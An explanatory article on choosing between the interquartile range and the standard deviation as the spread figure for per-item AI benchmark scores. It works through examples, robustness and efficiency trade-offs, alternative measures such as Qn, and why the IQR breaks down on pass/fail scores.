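# Interquartile range or standard deviation for per-item benchmark scores

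## What a spread figure is for

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions, prompts or tasks, called *items*, that researchers give a model to measure what it can do. The number a model receives on one item is its *per-item score*. If the model attempts the item several times, this is the average over those attempts. A benchmark of 500 items yields 500 scores per model. Reports usually give the mean of these scores, and often a second number after a "±" sign.

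That second number usually comes from the standard deviation (SD), which measures how far the scores lie from their mean. A few extreme scores can change the SD a lot, so for some kinds of data statisticians prefer the interquartile range (IQR), the width of the middle half of the scores. Whether benchmark reports should do the same depends on what readers need the number for.

### Ten scores worked by hand

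Suppose a model answers ten questions and a grader checks each answer against ten criteria, so an answer that meets six scores 0.6.

| Item | Score | Distance from mean | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.3 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| 6 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 8 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.01 |
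| 9 | 0.9 | +0.2 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.6 | −0.1 | 0.01 |

The scores add up to 7.0, so the mean is 0.70. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.36. Dividing that by n − 1, or 9, gives a variance of 0.04, and its square root is the SD, 0.20. *Measures of Scale*, part of the statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards agency, describes the variance as "roughly" the average squared distance from the mean. It is only roughly the average because the divisor is 9 instead of 10. The mean comes from the same ten scores, which makes the distances a little too small, and the smaller divisor compensates. Dividing by 10 would give an SD of 0.19, but with hundreds of items the choice of divisor would make almost no difference.

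The IQR needs the scores in order: 0.3, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth, is 0.65. The lower quartile, or 25th percentile, is the middle of the lower five scores, 0.6. The upper quartile, or 75th percentile, is the middle of the upper five, 0.9. The IQR is the gap between the quartiles, 0.30. (Statistical packages place quartiles by slightly different rules, which can matter when there are few items. On these ten scores the usual rules agree.)

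If the items are independent, the standard error of the mean is the SD divided by the square root of the number of items. For the same table, that is 0.20 / √10, or about 0.063.

### Variation across items and uncertainty of the mean

Both "0.70 ± 0.20" and "0.70 ± 0.06" are correct summaries of the same ten scores in the table. A reader who saw them in separate reports could easily conclude that the second described a steadier model.

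The ±0.20 is the SD, which describes how much the model's scores vary from question to question. The ±0.06 is the standard error, which describes how much the mean might have differed with ten other questions of the same sort. With many items, the measured mean falls within one standard error of the true mean about two thirds of the time, according to course notes from the University of Edinburgh.

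Even when a model has answered every question in a benchmark, its mean score is an uncertain estimate of its underlying skill. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions, because the aim is to measure that skill rather than performance on one particular list. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing evaluation results, starts from the same premise. Someone who cared only about these ten questions could ignore the sampling of items, and the only uncertainty left would be that the model might answer differently on another run.

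Adding items affects the two quantities differently. Suppose the pool of possible questions has an SD of 0.20 and an IQR of 0.30:

| Number of items | SD across items | IQR across items | Standard error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 0.20 | about 0.30 | 0.063 |
| 40 | about 0.20 | about 0.30 | 0.032 |
| 160 | about 0.20 | about 0.30 | 0.016 |
| 640 | about 0.20 | about 0.30 | 0.008 |

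Adding items to a benchmark makes its SD and IQR more accurate estimates of the pool's values, but does not shrink them towards zero. The standard error does shrink, halving each time the number of items quadruples.

Averaging more attempts at each item lowers the SD of per-item scores, but only to a limit. Miller splits the variance of a per-item score into two parts. The first is the variance of the items' true average scores, a property of the question population that experimenters can't reduce. The second comes from the randomness of individual answers and is divided by the number of attempts averaged. In Miller's example, answers are right or wrong and the chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, so the fixed part is 1/12 and the random part is 1/6 for a single attempt. With one attempt per question, the variance is 1/4 and the SD is 0.50. The SD falls to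 0.34 with five attempts and approaches 0.29 as the number of attempts grows. Two reports can therefore give different SDs for the same model on the same items because one averaged more attempts.

*SafeLLM4SE* (Ortin, 2026), a reporting standard for AI systems that write software, also distinguishes variability from uncertainty, though the variability there is between repeated runs of a benchmark. In a hypothetical comparison, two models have nearly the same average success rate over 100 runs, 0.529 and 0.540, but their SDs are 0.175 and 0.344, so the second model's results vary about twice as much. The 95% confidence interval for the second model's mean still extends only 0.067 either way, because 100 runs are enough to estimate the mean fairly precisely despite the variation between them.

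### Pass/fail, bounded and unbounded scores

How informative an SD or IQR is depends on the values a per-item score can take. The simplest is a *pass/fail score*, which is either 0 or 1. For example, Inspect Evals' *AIME 2026* (2026) gives a model 30 problems from an American high-school mathematics competition. Every answer is an integer, which the scorer marks correct or incorrect.

A *bounded score* has a fixed lowest and highest value and can fall anywhere in between. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) introduced a set of game-like environments whose rules an AI agent must work out for itself, each scored from 0% to 100%. These bounds come partly from the scoring formula, which *VISTA* (2026) gives in full. For each completed level, the formula divides a human benchmark number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result. If the human figure is 20 actions and the agent needs 40, the level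 scores 25%. If the agent needs 10, the square is 400%, but the formula caps it at 115%. The formula then takes a weighted average over levels and applies a further cap, which depends on how many levels the agent finished, to keep the environment's score within 100%; without the caps, one exceptionally efficient level could outweigh all the others.

An *unbounded score* has no fixed limit on at least one side. Common examples are cost, running time, output length and speed-up. Leaderboards now often print these next to accuracy. For example, Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* (2026) lists cost, duration and tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) per test. Terminal-Bench gives coding agents real tasks at a command line. In the leaderboard for its current version, on Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page, a full run costs from about $100 for GPT-6 Luna to about $9,600 for Sonnet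 5. Running time is less clear-cut, because Terminal-Bench stops every task after eight hours, which makes the time bounded.

Whoever writes the scoring rule chooses the kind of score, and the same answers can be scored in more than one way. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) scores 615 questions by the share of rubric criteria that each answer meets, which is a bounded score. It also reports a pass/fail version in which an answer counts only if it meets every criterion. Under that stricter rule, the ten answers in the table above would have a mean of 0 instead of 0.70, and their SD and IQR would also be 0, because none of them met all ten criteria. Averaging can turn pass/fail results into a bounded score, as when five attempts at one task give a per-item score of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and so on up to 1.

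### What evaluation software reports

Most evaluators report whatever their software computes. In Inspect, the evaluation library of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), most built-in scorers report accuracy and standard error by default, and two others report mean and standard error, according to UK AISI's *Standard Scorers*. Inspect Evals' *Best Practices for Evaluations*, a guide for contributors to a collection of ready-made Inspect tests, lists the same pairs as the minimum. An evaluator who keeps these defaults will therefore publish the uncertainty of the mean but no measure of variation across items.

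The built-in metrics that users can request in UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics* include the mean, variance, SD, standard error, bootstrap standard error (which the software calculates by redrawing the items many times) and confidence intervals, but not the IQR. LatticeFlow AI's *Metrics* recommends the SD, minimum and maximum for continuous scores whose spread matters.

Adding the quartiles to Inspect takes a few lines. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.scorer*, the library's reference page, a metric may return several named numbers at once, so one function can supply all four:

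```python
import numpy as np
from inspect_ai.scorer import Metric, SampleScore, Value, metric

@metric
def quartiles() -> Metric:
    def compute(scores: list[SampleScore]) -> Value:
        x = [s.score.as_float() for s in scores]
        q1, med, q3 = np.percentile(x, [25, 50, 75])
        return {"q1": float(q1), "median": float(med),
                "q3": float(q3), "iqr": float(q3 - q1)}
    return compute
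```

The evaluator then passes `metrics=[mean(), stderr(), std(), quartiles()]` to the task. The list has to include the standard metrics because a custom list replaces the defaults. By default, Inspect averages repeated attempts before it computes metrics, so `quartiles()` receives one score per item. For the ten numeric scores above, it returns quartiles of 0.6 and 0.9 and an IQR of 0.3.

### The case for the interquartile range

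The proposal is to report the IQR of per-item scores instead of the SD. The argument for it starts from the fact that the SD squares each score's distance from the mean. NIST points out that a value 2 units from the mean adds 4 to the sum of squares, while a value 10 units away adds 100. In the ten-item table, item 5 is a tenth of the benchmark but accounts for 0.16 of the 0.36 sum of squares, or 44% of the variance. The IQR would be the same if item 5 had scored 0 instead of 0.3.

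*Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) calls the SD a poor measure for repeated model estimates because one extreme response can dominate it and because its breakdown point (the smallest share of bad data that can make a statistic useless) is zero. It recommends the median absolute deviation, a measure related to the IQR that takes the median distance of the values from their median. Ortin more cautiously keeps the SD as the default and offers the IQR for highly skewed or heavy-tailed distributions.

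Both sources discuss repeated answers or runs, where an outlier can mean something different than it does across items. If a model estimates the salt in a recipe ten times and one estimate is wildly off, that estimate is probably a mistake, and a summary that ignores it loses little. An item on which a model does unusually badly might be a broken question, but it might equally be the most informative question in the benchmark. NIST advises choosing a measure according to whether the centre or the tails of the data matter more, and the IQR uses only the middle portion. The IQR also cannot replace the SD in the standard error formula, so an evaluator who wants error bars on a mean still has to compute the SD.

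### Reading a published "±"

Some papers label their spread figures. *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models* (2025) labels its columns "mean ± s.e.", which is enough. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) reports the mean and SD over five seeds (runs with different random starting points). This SD measures variation between runs and doesn't show how much scores vary between items.

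Spread figures on leaderboards are harder to interpret. The Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard lists GPT-5.5 at 83.4% ± 2.2 without a note on what the 2.2 is. The benchmark has 89 tasks, and the submission command runs each one five times. If the model had the same chance of success on every task, the five-attempt averages would still have an SD of about 17 points. If it always solved some tasks and never solved the others, the SD would be about 37. A figure of 2.2 is therefore far too small to be the SD across tasks. Dividing those SDs by √89 gives standard errors of 1.8 to 3.9 points, so 2.2 could well be a standard error for the sampling of tasks. It could also be a confidence interval for run-to-run noise alone, and there isn't enough information in the figure to tell which.

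For version 4.0, Snorkel AI explains that the margin in Opus 5.5's score of 64.8% ± 3.1 reflects run-to-run variance. The margin therefore excludes uncertainty from the choice of tasks, which is often larger. For an agent with 64.2% accuracy, All the Noises, a site of benchmark noise estimates, lists standard errors of 5.4, 5.1 and 1.7 points. The column labels suggest that these are the total, the part due to the choice of tasks and the part due to rerunning the model. The numbers fit that reading, since √(5.1² + 1.7²) is about 5.4. The distinction affects rankings. A LessWrong post, *terminal bench leaderboard rankings luck or skill*, reanalysed the public results of Terminal-Bench 2.0, treating the tasks as a sample, and found that 24 of 25 neighbouring pairs on the leaderboard were statistically indistinguishable.

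If a report doesn't label its spread figure, readers can ask its authors questions similar to those in a conference checklist that *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) reproduces. Is the figure an SD, a standard error or the half-width of a confidence interval, and at what confidence level? Does it cover variation between items, between runs, or both? How did they calculate it? For benchmarks, it also helps to know how many items there were and how many attempts went into each score. With those answers, a reader can often convert one figure to another. For example, multiplying a plain standard error of 0.063 on ten independent items by √10 gives the SD of 0.20. The quartiles can't be calculated this way, so anyone who wants the IQR has to ask for the per-item scores.

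## How a few items change the standard deviation and the interquartile range

Anyone with the per-item scores can calculate exactly how much a single item adds to the SD. The algebra takes four steps and explains most of the difference between the SD and the IQR.

### One added item

Suppose the scores on n − 1 items have mean m and variance s², and an evaluator adds an nth item with score x.

1. The mean moves from m to m + (x − m)/n.
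2. The squared distances of the old items from their own mean add up to (n − 2)s². Measuring from the new mean instead adds (x − m)²/n² for each of the n − 1 old items.
3. The new item lies (x − m)(n − 1)/n from the new mean, so its squared distance is (x − m)²(n − 1)²/n².
4. The terms from steps 2 and 3 that contain (x − m)² add up to (x − m)²(n − 1)/n. Dividing the whole sum of squares by n − 1 gives the result:

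**new variance = (n − 2)/(n − 1) × s² + (x − m)²/n**

Adding an item raises the variance if its score is more than about one SD from the old mean, and lowers it slightly if the score is closer.

Suppose a coding agent spends an average of $10 per task over 99 tasks, with an SD of $2. On the hundredth task it gets stuck in a loop and spends $200. The first term of the formula is 98/99 × 4, or 3.96, and the second is 190²/100, or 361. The variance rises from 4 to about 365, and the SD rises from $2 to $19.10.

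Nearly all of that comes from the second term. When one item is this far out, the SD is roughly its distance from the mean divided by √n, here $190/10 = $19, and the spread of the other items has little effect. If the 99 ordinary tasks had an SD of $1, the SD of all 100 would be $19.03; with an SD of $4, it would be $19.41.

The IQR barely changes. If the costs of the 99 ordinary tasks follow a normal distribution, their quartiles are about $8.65 and $11.35, so the IQR is about $2.70. Adding the expensive task moves each quartile up by less than one place in the ordering, which raises the IQR to about $2.73. Adding a task costing $12 would have had the same effect as adding one costing $200, because both are above the upper quartile.

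A single odd item affects the SD less in a larger benchmark. With 9,999 ordinary tasks and one that costs $200, the SD would be $2.76. But if an agent gets stuck on one task in a hundred, it will get stuck on about 100 tasks in 10,000, and the SD will stay near $19 however large the benchmark is.

The *influence function* of a statistic is roughly how much the statistic changes when one item is added, multiplied by the number of items. Rousseeuw's lecture slides *Robust Statistics* (2019) give it for normal data with a mean of 0 and an SD of 1. For an added item with score x, the influence function of the SD is (x² − 1)/2, which has no upper limit. That of the IQR, rescaled to match the SD, never exceeds 1.167. In a benchmark of 100 items with normally distributed scores, adding an item 3 SDs from the mean raises the SD by about 4%, and adding one 10 SDs away raises it by about 41%, but no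 single added item can raise the IQR by much more than 1%.

An extreme item can also inflate the SD so much that a rule based on the SD fails to flag it. Rousseeuw and Hubert (2017), in *Anomaly Detection by Robust Statistics*, take five measurements of a length, all between 6.25 and 6.34, and misplace the decimal point in one so that 6.31 becomes 63.1. This raises the SD from 0.035 to 25.41. A common rule flags any value more than 2.5 SDs from the mean, but the mistyped value is only 1.79 SDs away, so the rule misses it. The formula above implies that one item, however extreme, can't lie more than (n − 1)/√n SDs from a mean that includes it, and for five items that limit is 1.79.

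### The breakdown point

Replacing enough scores with arbitrary values can make a measure of spread useless, either by making it grow without limit (explosion) or by shrinking it to zero while the unreplaced scores still vary (implosion). Rousseeuw bases the breakdown point on whichever takes fewer replacements.

Replacing a single score can make the SD arbitrarily large, because the term (x − m)²/n grows without limit as that score moves away from the others. One item is 1/n of the benchmark, a share that tends to 0% as the benchmark grows, so statisticians give the SD a breakdown point of 0%.

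Suppose 100 items are sorted from lowest to highest score, with the upper quartile between the 75th and 76th. Raising the top 24 scores to a billion doesn't change the IQR, because the 75th and 76th scores stay the same. Raising the top 25 also changes the 76th score, and with it the upper quartile, so the IQR's breakdown point is 25%. Reducing the IQR to zero requires changing more scores, since about half the items have to share one value.

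These figures describe the worst case for unbounded scores. On a bounded score, no item can be arbitrarily extreme.

The breakdown point also does not distinguish broken items from informative ones. An adversarial item, chosen because models do badly on it, counts as contamination even if its score is accurate, because it comes from a different source than the other items.

### Contamination below the breakdown point

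Because the IQR has a breakdown point of 25%, 20% contamination can change it, but only by a bounded amount.

Suppose scores follow a normal distribution, and something moves a share e of them, picked regardless of their size, far above the others. The unmoved items make up 1 − e of the total and include the quarter of all items that lie below the new lower quartile, so 0.25/(1 − e) of the unmoved items fall below that quartile. By the same reasoning, 0.75/(1 − e) of them fall below the new upper quartile. At e = 10%, these fractions are 0.278 and 0.833, which put the quartiles 0.59 original SDs below the original mean and 0.97 above it. The IQR is then 1.56 original SDs, up 15% from 1.35.

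Klooster and Nielsen (2025) prove the general result in *On (in)consistency of M-estimators under contamination*. It also covers outliers on both sides and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. The table applies the result to outliers on the upper side only, and each entry is the measure divided by its value on clean data. The outliers in the SD column are 10 SDs above the mean. Their distance doesn't affect the other two columns as long as they lie well beyond the good items.

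| Share of outliers | SD | IQR | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.41 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 5% | 2.39 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| 10% | 3.15 | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| 15% | 3.69 | 1.28 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 4.10 | 1.50 | 1.38 |
| 24% | 4.36 | 1.97 | 1.53 |

When outliers make up no more than about 5% of the items, the IQR is close to what it would have been without them. At 20% it is 50% larger, and at 24% it has nearly doubled. These figures are for the worst case, where all the outliers are on one side, as they tend to be for costs and running times. If the 20% were split evenly between the two ends, the IQR would grow by 32% instead of 50%.

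Collecting more items doesn't correct this, because the IQR converges to the wrong value. Simulations by Klooster and Nielsen show the same problem with the median. In one, 20% of the values lay far above the rest, which came from a normal distribution centred on 0. More data didn't reduce the median's error, which was 0.315 SDs too high with 25 observations and 0.318 with 400. The mean's error was much larger, at 0.97 and 1.18. They conclude that valid inference with estimators of this kind seems to require a detailed model of the contamination. For a benchmark, that means finding out which items come from a different source. If an evaluator suspects that a fifth of the items are broken, switching from the SD to the IQR won't give the spread of the sound ones.

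### The cost in precision

The IQR is more resistant to extreme scores than the standard deviation, but less precise. It depends only on the scores at two points in the ordering and ignores how far the other scores lie from them, so it discards information that is useful when the data are clean.

Statisticians measure the loss of precision as *efficiency*. In large samples, an estimator with 50% efficiency needs twice as many observations as the best available one to reach the same precision. The SD is the best estimator of spread on normal data. Rousseeuw gives the IQR an efficiency of 37% on such data, so it needs about 2.7 times as many items (1/0.37) to match the SD's precision.

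With 100 items from a normal distribution, the standard error of the SD is about 7% of its value, and that of the IQR is about 12%. Reducing the IQR's standard error to 7% would take about 272 items, and many benchmarks have a few hundred items or fewer. Two models whose scores are equally variable could easily have IQRs that differ by 15% on separate sets of 100 items.

An example in Rousseeuw's slides suggests how rough the IQR can be in a small sample. It uses the logarithms of ten people's incomes, nine of them between 9.52 and 10.47 and the tenth at 15.21. Including the tenth person raises the SD from 0.27 to 1.68, but the rescaled IQR only from 0.13 to 0.17. Rousseeuw presents this as a success for the IQR, and it does show that the IQR resists outliers. But for the nine ordinary incomes, the SD is twice the rescaled IQR, even though the two are supposed to estimate the same quantity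 when there are no outliers. The rescaled IQR of these nine incomes also depends on the rule for placing the quartiles. The figure of 0.13 agrees with the default rule in the statistics language R, while the formula printed on the slides uses different incomes as the quartiles and gives 0.36.

### Tukey's contaminated normal

The efficiency of 37% assumes exactly normal data. In 1960 the statistician John Tukey examined what happens when the data are only nearly normal. In his model, most observations come from a normal distribution, and a small share come from another normal distribution with the same centre but three times the SD. A histogram of such data looks almost normal.

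Tukey compared the SD with the *mean deviation*, the average distance from the centre without any squaring. Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the efficiency of Gini's mean difference*, recount the result. On purely normal data the mean deviation has 88% of the SD's efficiency, but with less than 1% of the wider distribution mixed in, it is already the more efficient of the two. This surprised most statisticians at the time and helped to found the field of robust statistics. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) gives a more extreme case, in which occasional jumps of 5 SDs make the mean deviation five times as efficient as the SD. (The book abbreviates the mean deviation to "MAD", the usual abbreviation for the median absolute deviation, which is a different statistic.)

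The SD loses precision because its own sampling error depends on the fourth power of the scores' distances from the mean. Write κ for the average fourth power of those distances divided by the square of the variance, a ratio called the *kurtosis*. For a large sample, the standard error of the SD, as a fraction of the SD, is about

**√((κ − 1) / 4n)**

A normal distribution has κ = 3, so the relative standard error of the SD is 1/√(2n), or 7% for 100 items. Rare extreme scores can raise κ greatly because it depends on the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean. Mixing in 1% of Tukey's wider distribution raises κ to 4.6 and increases the relative variance of the SD by about 80%.

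The same change affects the IQR less, because its precision depends only on how densely the scores cluster around the quartiles. The table gives the standard error of each statistic for 100 items, as a percentage of the statistic's value.

| Share from the wider distribution | SD | IQR |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.1% | 11.7% |
| 1% | 9.5% | 11.7% |
| 3% | 11.9% | 11.7% |
| 5% | 12.9% | 11.8% |
| 10% | 13.5% | 11.9% |

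The IQR overtakes the SD at just under 3%. Few real sets of scores are within 3% of perfectly normal, so the 2.7-fold penalty probably overstates the IQR's disadvantage for most unbounded scores.

With rarer and more extreme items, the SD for the same agent can depend mostly on how many of them happen to be in the sample. Suppose the coding agent spends $200 on 1% of all possible tasks. A fresh set of 100 tasks has a 37% chance of containing none of these, which makes the SD about $2. It has a 37% chance of containing one, which makes the SD about $19, and an 18% chance of containing two, which makes it about $27. The IQR will be close to $2.70 in all three cases, so it is far more repeatable, but it doesn't show that the agent sometimes spends $200. An evaluator who wants to know about those tasks should count them rather than rely on either figure.

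### The factor 1.349

In a normal distribution the quartiles lie 0.6745 SDs on either side of the mean, so the IQR is 1.349 times the SD. Dividing an IQR by 1.349, or multiplying it by 0.7413, gives the *normalised IQR*, which estimates the SD. The rescaled figures in the earlier examples are normalised IQRs.

The conversion is only as good as the assumption of normality. For other shapes, the ratio can be quite different:

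| Shape of the scores | IQR ÷ SD | Normalised IQR ÷ SD |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform (all values in a range equally likely) | 1.73 | 1.28 |
| Normal | 1.35 | 1.00 |
| Exponential (many small values, a long upper tail) | 1.10 | 0.81 |
| Lognormal (logarithms are normal with an SD of 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 |

If task costs were lognormal, as in the last row, a normalised IQR reported as a "robust SD" would be half the true SD, even with unlimited data and no faulty items, because the two statistics measure different things when the data aren't normal. A plain IQR, reported with the quartiles, avoids this error because it isn't presented as an estimate of the SD.

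Rousseeuw advises checking whether software includes the factor. In R, for example, `mad` multiplies by its own factor of 1.4826 by default, while `IQR` returns the plain difference between the quartiles. A reader who compares the two outputs without knowing this will think they disagree.

### The median absolute deviation, Sn and Qn

The IQR is the best known of the resistant measures of spread, but in theory it is the least resistant. Its breakdown point is 25%, while the MAD's is 50%. No reasonable measure of spread can have a higher breakdown point than 50%, because when more than half of the data are bad, there is no way to calculate which values are good.

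In 1993 Rousseeuw and Christophe Croux proposed two more measures, *Sn* and *Qn*, which keep the 50% breakdown point and waste less information. Sn takes the median distance from each score to the others, then the median of those medians. Qn sorts the distances between all pairs of scores and takes the value about a quarter of the way up. Each measure has a multiplier that makes it match the SD on normal data. The last column of the table shows all five measures for the ten scores from the worked example, without corrections for small samples.

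| Measure | Breakdown point | Efficiency on normal data | Multiplier | Ten scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD | 0% | 100% | none | 0.20 |
| IQR | 25% | 37% | 0.7413 | 0.22 |
| MAD | 50% | 37% | 1.4826 | 0.22 |
| Sn | 50% | 58% | 1.1926 | 0.36 |
| Qn | 50% | 82% | 2.2191 | 0.22 |

Qn does better on both counts. On clean data, it needs about 1.2 times as many items as the SD to be equally precise, while the IQR and the MAD each need 2.7 times as many. A laptop can sort the 124,750 pairwise differences from a 500-item benchmark almost instantly, and much faster methods exist for longer lists. Nunkesser (2026), in *Exact Online Q_n Estimation*, notes that a 2023 paper corrected Qn's multiplier after finding an error that also appears in the international standard ISO 13528:2015. Older sources give the multiplier as 2.2219, which differs from the corrected value by about 0.1%, too little to matter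 in a benchmark report.

Rousseeuw prefers the MAD to the IQR because both respond to a single outlier in the same way, but the MAD tolerates twice as much contamination. On a symmetric sample the choice makes little practical difference, because the IQR is exactly twice the MAD. On skewed data, the quartiles and median together show the skew, while the MAD does not. Suppose task costs follow an exponential distribution with a mean of $10. The median is $6.93, and the quartiles are $2.88 and $13.86. The upper quartile is $6.93 above the median and the lower one only $4.05 below it, so a reader can see the long upper tail. The MAD is a single figure, $4.81, that treats distances above and below the median alike.

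Sn and Qn don't measure from a centre, so they suit skewed data better than the MAD does. In astronomy, *A New 1.4GHz Radio Continuum Map of the Sky South of Declination* (2013) routinely replaced the MAD with Sn, citing its higher efficiency and good behaviour with asymmetric distributions. But each of these measures is a single number and can't show which side the long tail is on. They are also hard to explain to a reader who wants to know what a typical task costs, whereas "Half the tasks cost between $2.88 and $13.86" needs no explanation. For benchmark reports, that seems a stronger argument for the quartiles than anything in the table of breakdown points. Qn is the better choice for an evaluator who needs one resistant estimate of the SD from roughly normal scores.

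### Scores that jump near a quartile

These results all assume that scores are spread fairly smoothly around the quartiles. Bernstein (2025), in *Robust statistics for rejection-sampling timings*, shows that the IQR can be unstable when they aren't. The simplest example is the number of coin flips needed to get heads, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on. Exactly 75% of the outcomes are 1 or 2, so the upper quartile of a large sample is 2 about half the time and 3 about half the time, depending on a handful of flips. The lower quartile is 1, so the IQR is either 1 or 2, and a tiny amount of contamination is enough to change it from one to the other.

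Bernstein encountered the problem in eBACS, a long-running project that times cryptographic software. The project had reported medians and quartiles from the start because interruptions to the computer sometimes distorted the means. But some programs repeat a random step until it succeeds, so their running times cluster around the times for one attempt, two attempts, three attempts and so on. For one key-generation program, the jumps between clusters fall at about the 29th, 49th, 64th and 74th percentiles. The jump at the 74th is close to the upper quartile, and the jump at the 49th is so close to the median that even 10,000 timings would not give a stable median. An AI agent that retries a failed task from the beginning could produce costs with the same pattern.

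Bernstein's remedy is to replace each quartile with an average of the scores around it. The "stabilised" lower quartile is the mean of the scores between the 12.5th and 37.5th percentiles, and the upper one is the mean between the 62.5th and 87.5th. For the coin flips, these quartiles are 1 and 2.5, and they stay close to those values in large samples. On normal data the gap between them is 1.387 SDs, nearly the same as the ordinary IQR. The breakdown point falls from 25% to 12.5%, because high outliers enter the upper average once they make up more than an eighth of the scores.

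## Why the interquartile range fails on pass/fail scores

A sorted list of pass/fail scores contains a single jump, from the last 0 to the first 1. The IQR of these scores depends only on where that jump falls, and Bernstein's timings showed that the IQR is unstable when a jump lies close to a quartile.

### What the SD and IQR add to accuracy

Let p be a model's accuracy, the share of items it gets right. The mean score is then also p. Each correct item lies 1 − p above the mean and each wrong one lies p below it, so the average squared distance is

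p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

and **SD = √(p(1 − p))**. The product is largest when p is 0.5, so the SD never exceeds 0.5. (Here the divisor is n instead of n − 1.)

The IQR of pass/fail scores is almost always 0 or 1. If a model gets more than 75% of the items right, fewer than a quarter of its scores are 0, so both quartiles are 1 and the IQR is 0. If it gets less than 25% right, both quartiles are 0 and the IQR is again 0. Between those limits, the lower quartile is 0 and the upper quartile is 1, so the IQR is 1. The only exceptions are accuracies of almost exactly 25% or 75%, where software that interpolates between neighbouring scores may return a fraction.

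| Accuracy | SD | IQR |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 0.140 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.300 | 0 |
| 76% | 0.427 | 0 |
| 74% | 0.439 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.500 | 1 |
| 26% | 0.439 | 1 |
| 24% | 0.427 | 0 |

When accuracy falls from 76% to 74%, the IQR jumps from 0 to 1, its lowest and highest possible values, while the SD rises by 0.012. Sampling alone can cause this jump. A model that would answer 76% of a large pool of questions correctly has about a 36% chance of scoring below 75% on 100 questions from that pool, so its IQR could easily be 0 on one test set and 1 on another.

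The SD is a sensible measure for pass/fail scores, but it is redundant. A model that scores 76% must have an SD of 0.427, and the standard error follows from the accuracy and the number of items. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, the paper behind the All the Noises site, Wang (2025) makes this criticism of Meta's Llama 3 report, where many tables include a standard error for each model that Wang calls "just a simple function of the accuracy". Reporting the SD can also mislead. As a model improves from 90% to 98%, its SD falls from 0.30 to 0.14, which looks like growing consistency but only reflects the higher accuracy. For pass/fail scores, it is enough to report the accuracy with an error bar and the number of items.

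### How far one item can move a bounded score

The case against the SD relied on extreme items, such as the $200 task among $10 ones. No item can be that extreme when scores run from 0 to 1. Suppose an evaluator changes one item's score from x to y, and let a be the mean score of the other n − 1 items.

1. The mean moves by (y − x)/n. Since x and y are at most 1 apart, that is at most 1/n.
2. By the algebra for one added item, the score x contributes (x − a)²(n − 1)/n to the sum of squares, and the rest of the sum does not depend on x.
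3. Changing x to y therefore changes the variance by [(y − a)² − (x − a)²] × (n − 1)/n².
4. Both squares lie between 0 and 1, so they differ by at most 1. The variance changes by at most (n − 1)/n², which is less than 1/n.

On a 100-item benchmark, one item can move the mean by at most one percentage point and the variance by less than 0.01, whereas one task in the cost example raised the variance from 4 to about 365. Repeating the calculation item by item shows that corrupting 5% of the items moves the mean by at most 5 points and the variance by less than 0.05. The SD's breakdown point of 0% therefore matters little for bounded scores.

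Changing one item's result can change the SD by up to about 1/√n, which is more than the variance can change, because the SD is the square root of the variance. The largest change occurs when all the other items have the same result. For example, the first failure among 100 items raises the SD from 0 to 0.10. The SD changes much less when accuracy is nearer the middle of the scale. At 76% accuracy, one more failure raises it from 0.427 to 0.433.

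On pass/fail scores, a single answer can change the IQR by the full width of the scale, so the IQR is more fragile than the standard deviation, even though it is supposed to be more resistant. Under numpy's default quartile rule, a model with 25 wrong answers out of 101 has an IQR of 0, and a 26th wrong answer raises it to 1.

These limits on the mean and the SD also hold for graded scores between 0 and 1, but for those scores the SD adds information that the mean doesn't give. No such score is smaller than its square, so a set of scores with mean m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), and reaches that limit only if every score is 0 or 1. The ten graded answers in the first worked example had a mean of 0.70. Their SD could have been as high as 0.46 but was 0.19, so most of the answers were partly right, which also makes their IQR informative.

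### Why a few failures supply most of the variance

In one sense, a few items can dominate the SD of pass/fail scores. Suppose a model gets 980 of 1,000 items right. Each of the 20 failures lies 0.98 from the mean and adds 0.9604 to the sum of squares, for a total of 19.2. Each correct item lies 0.02 from the mean and adds 0.0004, for a total of 0.4. The 2% of items that the model failed therefore account for 98% of the variance.

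In general, if a model passes a fraction p of the items, failures make up 1 − p of them and each has a squared distance of p² from the mean. Failures therefore contribute (1 − p)p² to a variance of p(1 − p), which is a share of p. They account for 98% of the variance at 98% accuracy and 60% at 60% accuracy. At 2% accuracy, nearly all of the variance comes from the few items the model solved.

These 20 failures differ from the $200 task, though they look similar to someone used to cost data. The $200 task outweighed the other 99 because of its size, which could have been anything, whereas each failure counts for exactly one item in the accuracy. Together, the 20 failures are the entire difference between this model and a perfect one. A second model at 96% has 40 failures instead of 20. Because the IQR ignores the lowest quarter of the scores, it is 0 for both models, and also for a third model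 at 80%.

### Comparing two models item by item

The IQR also fails when comparing two models on the same items. Suppose that on 1,000 items, only model A is correct on 50 (5%), only model B is correct on 20 (2%), and both are right or both are wrong on the other 930. Subtracting B's score from A's on each item gives 50 differences of +1, 20 of −1 and 930 of 0. The mean difference is 0.03, so A leads by 3 points, but the IQR of the differences is 0 because both quartiles are 0.

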